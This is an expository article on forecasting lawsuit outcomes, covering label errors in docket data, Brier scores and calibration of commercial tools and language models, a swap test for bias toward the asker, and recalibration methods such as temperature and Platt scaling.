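| Share of recorded losses that were settlements | Settled | Plaintiff lost | Plaintiff won | Plaintiffs' win rate without settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| One-quarter | 45% | 33% | 22% | 40% |
| Half | 56% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 67% | 11% | 22% | 67% |

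In the last row, the settlement rate would rise to the usual two-thirds. That may be too high for this sample, which includes many routine state cases, but even in the second row the plaintiffs' win rate changes by seven points.

An ordinary calibration test can't detect this error, because the same coding supplies both the training data and the answers. If the model gives 100 plaintiffs a 60% chance of losing and the record shows 60 losses, the model is calibrated for recorded losses. But if half of those 60 plaintiffs were paid, only 30 left with nothing. Some of the confident forecasts of a loss that were scored as correct may therefore involve plaintiffs who were satisfied with the result. The coding could also explain part of the settlement curve, since hidden settlements would make clear cases look as if a court had decided them.

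The problem is common in docket data. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022), a dataset of US class actions, counts uncontested dismissals as losses, and these make up 42% of its cases. For *Predicting Patent Litigation Outcomes Using Large Language Model-Based Data Extraction* (2026), Stoškus had a language model read docket entries from patent cases and checked 300 of its answers by hand. The model was right 81% of the time, and its most common error was to classify a settlement as a dismissal. All the wins he checked, for either side, were correct, since a verdict or judgment is clearly recorded. The problem should therefore affect forecasts of a plaintiff win less than forecasts of a loss.

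Stoškus argues that wrong labels make a model look worse than it is. That is true of random errors, but systematic errors can make a model look better, because it can learn them. If the clerks in one district rarely mention settlements, a model given the district can learn to predict "dismissed" for cases that settled, and those predictions will be scored as correct.

### Patent cases, motions and securities settlements

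Stoškus also compares each model's Brier score directly with the base rate, which Lera and colleagues don't do. He divided the outcome of a patent suit into three yes-or-no questions and reported the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate. A perfect model scores 1, the base rate scores 0, and a model that does worse than the base rate scores below 0.

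| Question | Method | AUC | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case survive dismissal? | Random forest | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| If so, does it reach a judgment instead of settling? | Random forest | 0.64 | −1.53 |
| | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| If so, does the patent holder win? | Random forest | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.77 | 0.18 |

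On the first question, the two methods discriminate equally well, but one has nearly twice the skill score of the other, probably because its probabilities are better calibrated. On the second, the random forest can tell some cases apart but does far worse than the base rate. Only 11% of the surviving cases reached a judgment, so always forecasting 11% gives a Brier score of 0.10. The random forest scored about 0.25, which is what always forecasting 50% would give.

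A likely cause is that Stoškus weighted the training cases so that the rare outcome counted as much in total as the common one. This helps a model detect rare outcomes, but it also makes it greatly overestimate their probability. A developer who checked only the AUC would miss this error.

These scores come from a random split of cases filed between 2003 and 2020. When Stoškus trained the gradient-boosted trees on cases filed before 2016 and tested them on later ones, the AUC for the second question fell from 0.72 to 0.56, close to chance. Patent litigation changed a great deal in those years. The Eastern District of Texas received 1,576 of the cases in his sample in 2015 and 89 in 2019. He gives no Brier scores for the later cases, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

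The results for the first question may also be inflated. The most useful input was the number of lawyers in the case, which may include lawyers who joined after the suit began. Long cases attract more lawyers, so a high count could indicate that the case had survived. The third question avoids some of these problems, but its test set has only 245 cases.

Predicting the ruling on a single motion from the parties' written arguments is a cleaner task, because the lawyers write their briefs before the judge rules, but it has proved difficult. *On Classifying the outcomes of Legal Motions*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares 36 models that used only the briefs. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the top ten were not statistically distinguishable from a simple baseline.

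In securities class actions, where investors sue a company together, the useful forecast is often how much the company will pay. Howrey and Dong (2026) found in several hundred settlements that measures of the complaint's tone and certainty improved predictions of this amount. Forecasts of amounts are calibrated when their ranges contain the actual payment as often as stated, so about 80% of payments should fall inside a model's 80% ranges. Better predictions of the amount don't show that the ranges are calibrated.

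### What commercial firms publish

Companies that sell litigation forecasts mostly advertise accuracy. Pre/Dicta, which forecasts how federal judges will rule on motions, claimed 86.7% accuracy for motions to dismiss at launch. According to LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), a user enters a case number and sees the chance that the judge will grant the motion, such as 93%. The company declined to reveal all the factors it uses. The article doesn't report how often judges grant such motions overall or how often they granted the ones rated at 93%, so a customer can't judge the accuracy claim or the percentage from it.

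Pre/Dicta's accuracy claim also covers only part of its product. LawNext's *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* (2023) notes that when the company added four more kinds of motion, it offered likelihoods for them without claiming to predict the outcome. LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was also selling percentage likelihoods for appeals and letting users swap one law firm for another to see how the odds changed. The only accuracy figure in that article is still the one for motions to dismiss, now 85%. Even a calibrated model could mislead a client who used the law-firm comparison, because firms that win more often may get better cases.

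Pre/Dicta (2023) says its forecasts do not depend on the facts of the case or on legal precedent, and bases them largely on the judge's biography and past rulings. Lera and colleagues found that the facts were the most useful inputs and that the judge's identity added little, although they forecast whole cases rather than single motions.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that another company, Theo AI, was right 85% of the time when it tested its system on cases from a litigation funder that specializes in personal injury. Funders try to pick winners, so a high share of these cases may have succeeded. Without knowing that share, we can't tell whether the 85% reflects forecasting skill or the funder's choice of cases.

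Other firms rate lawyers. Premonition, for example, counts judgments as wins for plaintiffs and dismissals as wins for defendants, and generally treats settlements as dismissals. A defense lawyer whose client pays a large settlement can therefore get credit for a win. The company doesn't assess how difficult each case was because it expects differences to even out over thousands of cases, but they won't if some lawyers consistently take harder ones. Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that academic rankings built from more than 60,000 case results picked the winning side about 60% of the time when each side won half of the test cases. The rankings predicted winners better than prestige, which had almost no relation to winning, but most of the uncertainty remained.

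One vendor does claim that its system is calibrated, but its own figures contradict the claim. Sabr Research's *Benchmarking Legal Logic* (2026) tests the system, SAGE, on 237 negligence appeals in state courts. SAGE was right 60.5% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its confidence was above 80%. Always predicting that the court would affirm would have been right 54.8% of the time. Sabr takes the rise from 60.5% to 70% as a sign that the system is "properly calibrated". The rise shows that SAGE's more confident forecasts were right more often, which is useful for deciding which cases need a closer look. But calibrated forecasts with confidence above 80% would have been right more than 80% of the time, so SAGE's confidence in these was at least ten points too high. Sabr doesn't report how many forecasts were in this group, so chance could account for some of the gap.

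## Language models asked for the odds

A lawyer can paste a complaint into a general-purpose chatbot and ask how likely her client is to win. The language model behind it will usually give her a percentage, but that percentage can vary widely for the same case depending on how she asks.

### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose a lawyer gives a model the file of a dismissed worker and wants the chance that the worker will win. (The figures are invented.)

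| Method | What the lawyer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Asks for a percentage | 65% |
| Repeated sampling | Asks "win or lose?" 100 times and counts the wins | 92% |
| Token probability | Asks for a one-word answer and reads the probability of "win" as the first token | 97% |

The 65% is text the model wrote, and nothing forces it to match how often such workers win. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a leading model's stated chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems with its results. The stated chances averaged 62%, but the model solved only 10% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.71. Litigators who forecast their own success were also overconfident, but by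 only seven points on average.

A model's general ability does not reliably predict how good its stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser.

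Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model's answers are. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60% would answer "rain" every time if she had to choose between "rain" and "dry", and a model can do the same with "win" and "lose". *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) reports running Gemini 1.5 Flash 20 times on the same 1,220 cases, with the randomness turned down. The results were identical in every run, and the model was right only 54% of the time. Counting its answers would have given every worker a chance of either 0% or 100%. More randomness would spread the answers out, but the count would then depend partly on the randomness setting.

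Taking a majority vote among several models has a similar weakness. When Manathunga and Doan gave eight models the facts of 14,225 cases, the models were right 84% of the time on average. The majority was right 86% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model. It would have been right about 98% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but they mostly made their mistakes on the same cases. Even a unanimous vote is therefore far from certain to be right.

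A better use of repetition is to ask for a percentage several times and average the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners in a tournament for AI forecasters combined several forecasts. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that all the answers share.

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write a particular word next, not how likely an event is. Several words, such as "win", "probably" or "the worker", could convey the same prediction, so the probability of just one of them leaves out the others. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, it may already have written that the worker will win, which makes the token "win" almost certain to follow even if the reasoning described the case as close. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success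 Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found, in line with other recent work, that raw token probabilities tend to be overconfident.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that stated numbers were more consistent than token probabilities in Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model. The test asks about a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sums were off by 0.12 with stated numbers and by 0.29 with token probabilities. The test covered one model and measured consistency rather than calibration, but the result suggests that a lawyer should ask for a percentage.

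She should also ask the model how the court will decide the case, not how the model would decide it. According to *Judge AI* (2026), GPT follows precedent in situations where human judges are influenced by sympathy for a party, so a model's own decision in such a case may be a poor predictor of the judge's.

### Four chatbots and a Supreme Court term

For *Predicting the Court*, Hayley Stillwell and Sean Harrington asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term started, so they could not have learned the rulings in their original training.

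The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual performance measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. A forecaster who knew which justices are conservative and which are liberal could have predicted many of the same votes without reading the briefs.

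The models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. A model can make this mistake badly and still have high accuracy. Suppose it gives each of the six conservative justices a 90% chance of voting to reverse and each of the three liberals a 10% chance, and the Court then reverses unanimously on a technical point. The model has correctly predicted the winner and six of the nine votes, but its Brier score on the votes is 0.28 because it was confidently wrong about three justices. A forecaster who gave every justice a 65% chance, roughly the overall rate of votes to reverse in the previous term, would have scored better, at 0.12.

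*The Economist* has put similar questions to language models in a project called SCOTUSbot. It began with headline cases from the 2024 term and then added several from the 2025 term. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) let members of the public compete against the models until July 1, 2026. The contest has too few cases to measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave reversal a 70% chance in each of ten cases, the share actually reversed would still differ from 70% by about 11 points on average. The organizers also chose some of the term's most consequential cases, and the chatbots' tendency to predict ideological splits harms their forecasts most in politically prominent cases.

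Specialized legal products have had even smaller tests. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) tested three of them (CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé) on a single case, using the same materials from *Chatrie v. United States* after oral argument. All three predicted reversal. Since the Court reverses in about seven cases out of ten, these predictions are little evidence of the products' forecasting ability, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the products tend to make the same mistakes.

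### Frontier models on European human-rights cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports both calibration and discrimination for two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Saka gave each model the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for the probability that the Court had found a violation. The Court had found a violation in half of the cases. For comparison, Saka trained a simple model on 9,000 other cases from the same court. It scores each paragraph by its words and word pairs, then averages the scores.

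| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| Word-count model | 0.84 | not reported | not reported |
| 50% in every case | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

The differences in AUC could easily be due to chance, so the language models ranked the cases no better than the word counts did. Their Brier scores were about a fifth lower than the score of a forecaster who always answers 50%. GPT-5.5 had the higher AUC of the two but the worse Brier score, which fits its larger calibration error.

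Chance alone cannot explain these calibration errors, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.09 with 200 cases in ten groups. Saka describes the raw probabilities from Opus as mildly overconfident. Both models were instructed to use the full range from 0 to 1 and not to cluster their answers around 0.5, which may have contributed to the overconfidence by leading them to give extreme probabilities for close cases.

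Forecasts also changed when the models scored a case paragraph by paragraph instead of as a whole. In one case, national courts had rejected an elderly man's paternity claim because he had brought it too late. Opus gave a violation a 70% chance when asked about the whole case, but its scores for the nine separate paragraphs averaged 79%. The Court did find a violation. Over all 200 cases, using the average of the paragraph scores lowered GPT-5.5's ECE from 0.21 to 0.13 but made its Brier score slightly worse. Neither figure changed much for Opus.

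These errors may not carry over to the Court's real caseload. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases from which Saka drew the balanced sample. A model that had learned this rate and started from 90% would look badly overconfident on that sample. Probabilities calibrated on the sample would be far too low for the full set, where violations are almost nine times as common as non-violations. A case rated at 50% would have about a 90% chance of a violation, and one rated at 20% would have about a 69% chance.

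Saka ran only the word-count model on all 1,000 cases. Its AUC was 0.83, but its Brier score of 0.111 was worse than the 0.092 from forecasting 89.8% for every case.

The language models' scores are also probably better than they would be for pending cases. The facts come from the final judgments, and the models may have read some of those judgments in training. Saka acknowledges this risk and told the models to reason from the facts alone. Such instructions don't work well, however. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited in the Metaculus review, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes.

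Saka works for a company called JudicialMind, and the paper recommends a system that decides which cases need human review. But its finding that two leading models rank cases no better than word counts does little to promote legal AI. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these court studies, but stronger ones have come out since.

### What a model can predict early in a dispute

The workers' compensation study shows how much a model's success can depend on the stage of the case at which the text was written. Manathunga and Doan used decisions of the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which settles disputes over benefits for injured workers. They gave the eight models either the "Issues", a list of the questions for the hearing, or the "Findings of Fact", the commission's account of what happened. The models had to answer 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, so the study measures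 accuracy but not calibration.

| Text | Language models, average accuracy | Trained word models, average accuracy | Always predicting a win for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 51% | 66% | 63% |
| Findings of Fact | 84% | 70% | 64% |

When given only the issues in each case, the language models did worse than someone who always predicted a win. The published figures imply that they predicted a win for about 35% of workers on average, while 63% won. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted a loss for about 97% of them. The language models got no examples and no base rate, whereas the trained models could learn from thousands of earlier outcomes that workers usually win. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a new claim will get a forecast with much the same limitation unless she supplies the base rate.

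The jump to 84% is weak evidence that the models can forecast. Manathunga and Doan assume that the facts exist before the hearing and that the parties could uncover them. But the commission writes its findings after weighing the testimony, so the findings can reveal the outcome. A worker deciding whether to file a claim has something closer to the list of issues.

The researchers removed names and dates, and the two models they checked could not identify the cases, so memory is less likely to explain the 84%. But all eight models are now old, and current ones may make better use of a short list of issues.

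Manathunga and Doan also tried 17 wordings of the question. With the issues as input, accuracy varied noticeably with the wording, although repeating the same question had hardly changed it. Asking a model to reason step by step made little difference. A lawyer will therefore learn more about how stable a forecast is by rewording her question than by repeating it.

### Are lawsuits harder than other questions?

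Language models have become very good at forecasting elections, economic figures and other public events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, ahead of every model on the ForecastBench benchmark (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander reported that specialized AI forecasters equaled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

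Some forecasters dispute the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with superforecasters' predictions from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the half of the benchmark drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms, where forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. None of the 527 forecasters, human and AI, reliably beat that price.

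These objections concern whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but it matters more to a client whether the skill carries over to lawsuits. The leading systems search for news, split a question into parts and combine several models. In one live test that the Metaculus review cites, removing the search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. A contract dispute in a county court usually has no news coverage and no market price. The most useful evidence is in the parties' files, which the system can't search unless a lawyer uploads them.

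Without these advantages, models may do little better on general questions than on legal ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored three models on Metaculus questions that had already resolved. On the 414 questions that the paper classes as clean, their Brier scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.25, while the human crowd scored 0.10. The scores on the full set of 568 imply that the models scored 0.02 or better on the other 154 questions, where the crowd scored about 0.04. The models probably memorized some of those 154 answers, since they beat the crowd there after trailing it badly on the clean questions.

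The scores of about 0.20 on European cases don't suggest that court outcomes are harder to forecast than public events, where scores were 0.21 to 0.25. But the comparison favors the court forecasts, since the models read facts that the Court had written up after deciding. The poor results from the workers' lists of issues are closer to what a client would face at the start of a dispute, though they come from weaker models. Ordinary lawsuits are probably harder to forecast than the public events in these benchmarks, mainly because so much of the evidence is private. A fair test would give the same current system questions about both lawsuits and public events before anyone knew the answers.

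Clients need an answer to a conditional question, "Who will win if a court decides?", and this may cause further problems. Scott Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

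The question "What will happen if we refuse this offer?" is harder still, because it is about the effect of a decision. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study such questions because they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, which is impossible with a lawsuit.

### Does the answer favor the side that asks?

Lawyers often describe cases in their clients' favor without meaning to. A model's forecast could reflect this slant, or it could favor the person asking. Either error would add to lawyers' existing overconfidence.

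In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), some models argued opposite sides of a legal dispute and others acted as judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of the trials, depending on the model acting as judge. The experiment tested judging rather than forecasting, and it didn't vary who was asking. But a forecast that depended on the order of the briefs would be just as unreliable as one that depended on who was asking.

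Models can also favor one answer whatever the question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes yes-or-no questions in an original and an altered form. One model, GPT-OSS, got 18% of the originals right and 78% of the altered ones because it had a strong tendency to answer "no". If a client and an opponent each asked such a model "Will I win?", both could get "no" for an answer.

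A lawyer can check for these problems with a swap test. She gives the model the same file in two separate conversations. In one she says she represents the plaintiff and asks for the plaintiff's chance of winning, and in the other she says she represents the defendant and asks for the defendant's chance. This copies the experiments that assigned law students to opposite sides of one case. If exactly one side can win, the two answers should add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the same rule to an event and its negation.

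Let a be the plaintiff's chance when the lawyer asks for the plaintiff, and b the defendant's chance when she asks for the defendant. Then

Lean toward the asker = a + b − 1

Suppose the model gives the plaintiff a 70% chance of winning in one conversation and the defendant a 50% chance in the other. These add up to 120%, so the lean is 20 points. Whatever the true chance is, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 20 points, so they average at least 10.

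The two events have to be exact opposites. If the case could settle, the two sides' chances of winning in court could properly add up to 60%. If the plaintiff might recover only part of her claim, both sides could call the result a win. A question such as "If a court decides this case, will it award the plaintiff any money?" avoids both problems. The lawyer should also ask each question more than once, since random variation could produce a small gap. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions between related forecasts as the normal result when people ask a language model each question separately.

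The obvious repair is to split the difference:

Adjusted chance for the plaintiff = (a + 1 − b)/2

In the example this gives (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 60%. That is the right answer if the model favors both askers equally, but one of the two forecasts may already have been right. If the true chance was 70%, averaging made a good forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* warns of this and suggests looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each number. For instance, if the model mentioned a damaging email in only one of the two conversations, knowing that is more useful to the lawyer than an average.

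A developer can run a tougher version by giving the model the plaintiff's own account in one conversation and the defendant's in the other. The two answers needn't add up to 100% in a single dispute, because the accounts contain different information, but their averages over many disputes should. If plaintiffs would win 45% of the disputes, a calibrated model's answers to plaintiffs would average 45% and its answers to defendants 55%. Averages of 60% and 65% would show that the model overrates whichever side describes the case. The test doesn't use outcomes, so it works even on disputes that settled.

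But a model can pass the swap test and still be badly calibrated. A model that always answers 50% passes, and so does one that gives a worker a 30% chance and the employer 70% when such workers win 63% of the time. The test can't detect an error that is the same in both conversations. The only way to find such an error is to compare the model's forecasts with the outcomes of decided cases.

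## Correcting a model's probabilities and letting it decline

A developer can correct a model's new forecasts by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes. If plaintiffs whom the model gave a 90% chance of winning won only 75% of the time, she can report 75% whenever the model produces 90%. This correction, called recalibration, changes the probability the client sees but not the model.

The developer first sets aside resolved cases that the model never saw in training. A model usually performs better on its training cases than on new ones, so a correction learned from them would be too small. She then fits a curve that turns the model's forecasts into probabilities matching the outcomes of those cases, and applies it to new cases. To check the curve, she needs a third set of cases, used for neither training nor fitting. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses the same three-way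 split.

All forecasts from one lawsuit belong in the same set, either the one used to fit the correction or the one used to test it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) corrects each past forecast with a curve fitted to all the others, and warns that the results may look too good because the fitting data includes other forecasts about the same question.

### Three ways to fit the curve

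The two simplest curves use the log-odds of a forecast, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Temperature scaling divides L by a number T. Platt scaling multiplies L by a number a and adds a number b:

Temperature scaling: corrected p = 1/(1 + e^(−L/T))

Platt scaling: corrected p = 1/(1 + e^(−(aL + b)))

Software finds the value of T, or the values of a and b, that minimize the log loss on the set-aside cases. The log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Like the Brier score, it heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

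Suppose the best T is 2. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A 90% forecast has odds of 9 to 1, the square root is 3 to 1, and the corrected forecast is 75%. The table adds a Platt curve that takes the same square root and then halves the odds:

| Model's forecast | Temperature scaling (T = 2) | Platt scaling (a = 0.5, b = −0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 60% |
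| 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 14% |

Temperature scaling pulls every overconfident forecast toward 50%, even in a court where plaintiffs rarely win. It can't move a forecast across 50%, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a constant, b. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), one small model stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.69 to 0.26, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03.

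Isotonic regression fits the curve without a formula, requiring only that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected value. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) calls this rule a monotone mapping. In the survey of US litigators, lawyers who put their chances at 66–75% met their goals about 60% of the time, and those who said 76–85% did so about 57% of the time. Isotonic regression would merge these two groups and give both 59%. It would also raise the lowest group's forecast from 27% to 48% and lower the highest group's to 70%.

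Merging groups discards some of the model's ability to tell cases apart. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, while Platt scaling kept them all. Isotonic regression also needs more data, because its flexible curve can fit chance variation. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared the two methods on eight problems and found that Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases, which is more similar cases than many courts decide in a decade.

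The correction can also make forecasts more extreme. Stiglitz's forecasts of Supreme Court cases seem to have been too cautious, as do those of many language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that Platt scaling improved the system's forecasts by pushing them toward 0 and 1. But the right amount differs between systems. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tried a = √3, a fixed value from earlier work that turns 70% into 81%, and the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.152 to 0.154.

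### What recalibration did for class actions

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with *a* > 0) keep forecasts in the same order, so they leave the AUC unchanged. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a study of general forecasting, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities from 0.104 to 0.034, and the AUC stayed at 0.72. The Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129, which closed only about a fifth of the gap with human forecasters, who scored 0.061. The rest of the gap came mainly from the humans' better discrimination.

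The 2022 study *ClassActionPrediction* found much the same with lawsuits. It trained four language models, all small by current standards, on the allegations in about 8,800 US class-action complaints. The models read roughly the first page of allegations and forecast whether the plaintiffs would "win". Temperature scaling reduced their ECE from 0.23–0.28 to 0.02–0.05. Accuracy was still only 65% to 66%, compared with 51% for always predicting a loss.

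These models must have been overconfident, because underconfident forecasts with 66% accuracy could have produced an ECE of at most about 0.16. The paper lists "optimal temperatures" of 0.13 to 0.22. Dividing the log-odds by these would have made the forecasts even more extreme, so the software evidently multiplied by them instead. For the worst-calibrated model, this turns a 99% forecast into about 65%.

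The study counts settlements as wins, and they make up 99% of all wins, a problem that scaling could not fix. A calibrated 70% therefore means roughly a 70% chance that the record will show a settlement, however small, and is almost no guide to what a judge would decide. The researchers also split the cases at random rather than by date, so the low ECE doesn't show that the correction would have held for later cases.

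They compared another model with legal experts, who were company employees and final-year law students. The experts read 200 complaints and were right 53% of the time. The model was right 63% of the time, and its ECE was 0.05 before scaling and 0.02 after, compared with 0.175 for the experts. But the experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 instead of stating probabilities, so their ECE depends on how one converts the ratings. And if the model's figures come from the same 200 complaints, the sample is too small to show that scaling improved this model's calibration, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance when sorted into five groups.

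There is some evidence that a correction can last for a year or two. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, fitted a temperature to European human-rights cases from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. The facts of these cases, too, came from final judgments. The ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.03 overall, and from 0.30 to 0.08 on the claims that divided the judges. The remaining error on those claims may mean that one temperature doesn't suit every kind of case, but with only 112 such claims, chance could explain most of it.

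A developer can correct each group of questions separately when some may need a different correction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate number to the Platt formula for each source of questions, with a penalty that keeps these numbers close to zero unless the data clearly support larger ones. The same method could give contract and employment cases different curves without fitting each one from scratch.

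### Adjusting for a new base rate

Sometimes a developer knows that the base rate has changed but has too few new cases to fit a curve. She can then adjust the odds directly. If π₀ is the base rate in the old cases and π₁ the rate in the new ones,

New odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

This follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds from the base rate by the strength of the evidence to get the odds for a case. The formula replaces the old base rate with the new one.

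Suppose plaintiffs won 60% of the cases a model was trained on but now win 40%. The base-rate odds have fallen from 3/2 to 2/3, so the developer multiplies every forecast's odds by 4/9. A 75% forecast has odds of 3 to 1, which become 1.33 to 1, or 57%. A 50% forecast becomes 31%. The same step should correct much of the error in the patent study, where a random forest was trained on cases weighted to make judgments and settlements equally common. Judgments actually made up 11% of the cases, so a 50% forecast of judgment should have been 11%.

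The model has to be calibrated before the adjustment. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that many models are overconfident and need correcting first. Otherwise the error carries over. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the error stays the same size in log-odds but can grow or shrink in probability. If the model in the example gives 90% when the old cases justified 75%, its forecast is 15 points too high. The adjustment lowers the forecast to 80%, but the right figure is 57%, so the error grows to 23 points.

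The formula also assumes that only the base rate has changed, so the cases plaintiffs win must look the same as before, and so must the cases they lose. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this kind of change from a change in how the facts relate to the outcome, which is generally hard to adapt to. If plaintiffs win less often because more people are filing weak claims of a familiar kind, the formula may work well. But if a new ruling makes a signed waiver fatal to a claim, the formula will adjust every forecast, when only those for plaintiffs who signed a waiver need correcting, and by a large amount.

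The formula can't correct forecasts for disputes that settle, because nobody knows their base rate. Fitting a new curve can't correct them either, because it would only match the forecasts to the outcomes of decided cases.

### How a base rate ruined a set of forecasts

Saka tested a proposal, common in writing about legal AI, to combine several mathematical tools for handling evidence. A language model scores each paragraph of a case for how strongly it points to a human-rights violation. One of the tools then treats the paragraphs as separate pieces of evidence. It starts from the odds of the base rate, b, and multiplies them by a ratio for each paragraph's score, pᵢ:

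Final odds = b/(1 − b) × Π { [pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] / [b/(1 − b)] }

Saka set b to 89.8%, the share of training cases with violations, but only half of the 200 test cases had violations. Applying this formula and the other tools to the scores raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5. Giving every test case a 0% chance of a violation would have produced an ECE of 0.50.

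In Saka's worked case, the base rate pulls the forecast away from a violation, although Saka blames it for pulling forecasts toward one. The nine paragraphs of the elderly man's paternity claim scored between 56% and 97%, yet the formula gave a violation only a 12% chance. Because the base rate b is 89.8%, any paragraph that scores lower counts as evidence against a violation, and five of the nine did. The formula counts the base rate once in favor of a violation and nine times against it, once for each paragraph, so the effect is greater in longer cases. When Saka used scores from the word-count model, the formula put 96% of cases at 0.000.

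Correcting the base rate alone wouldn't have fixed the forecasts. With b at 50%, the same nine scores give odds of about five million to one in favor of a violation. The formula treats the nine paragraphs as independent evidence, but they all describe the same events, so it counts the same facts repeatedly. A simple average of the scores avoids both problems. Saka also removed another tool, Dempster–Shafer combination, because about three-quarters of its definite answers were wrong.

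### Letting the model decline

A developer who can't make every forecast reliable can let the model decline some of them, which is called selective prediction. The model gives a forecast if its measured confidence in a case meets a threshold, and otherwise refers the case to a lawyer. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

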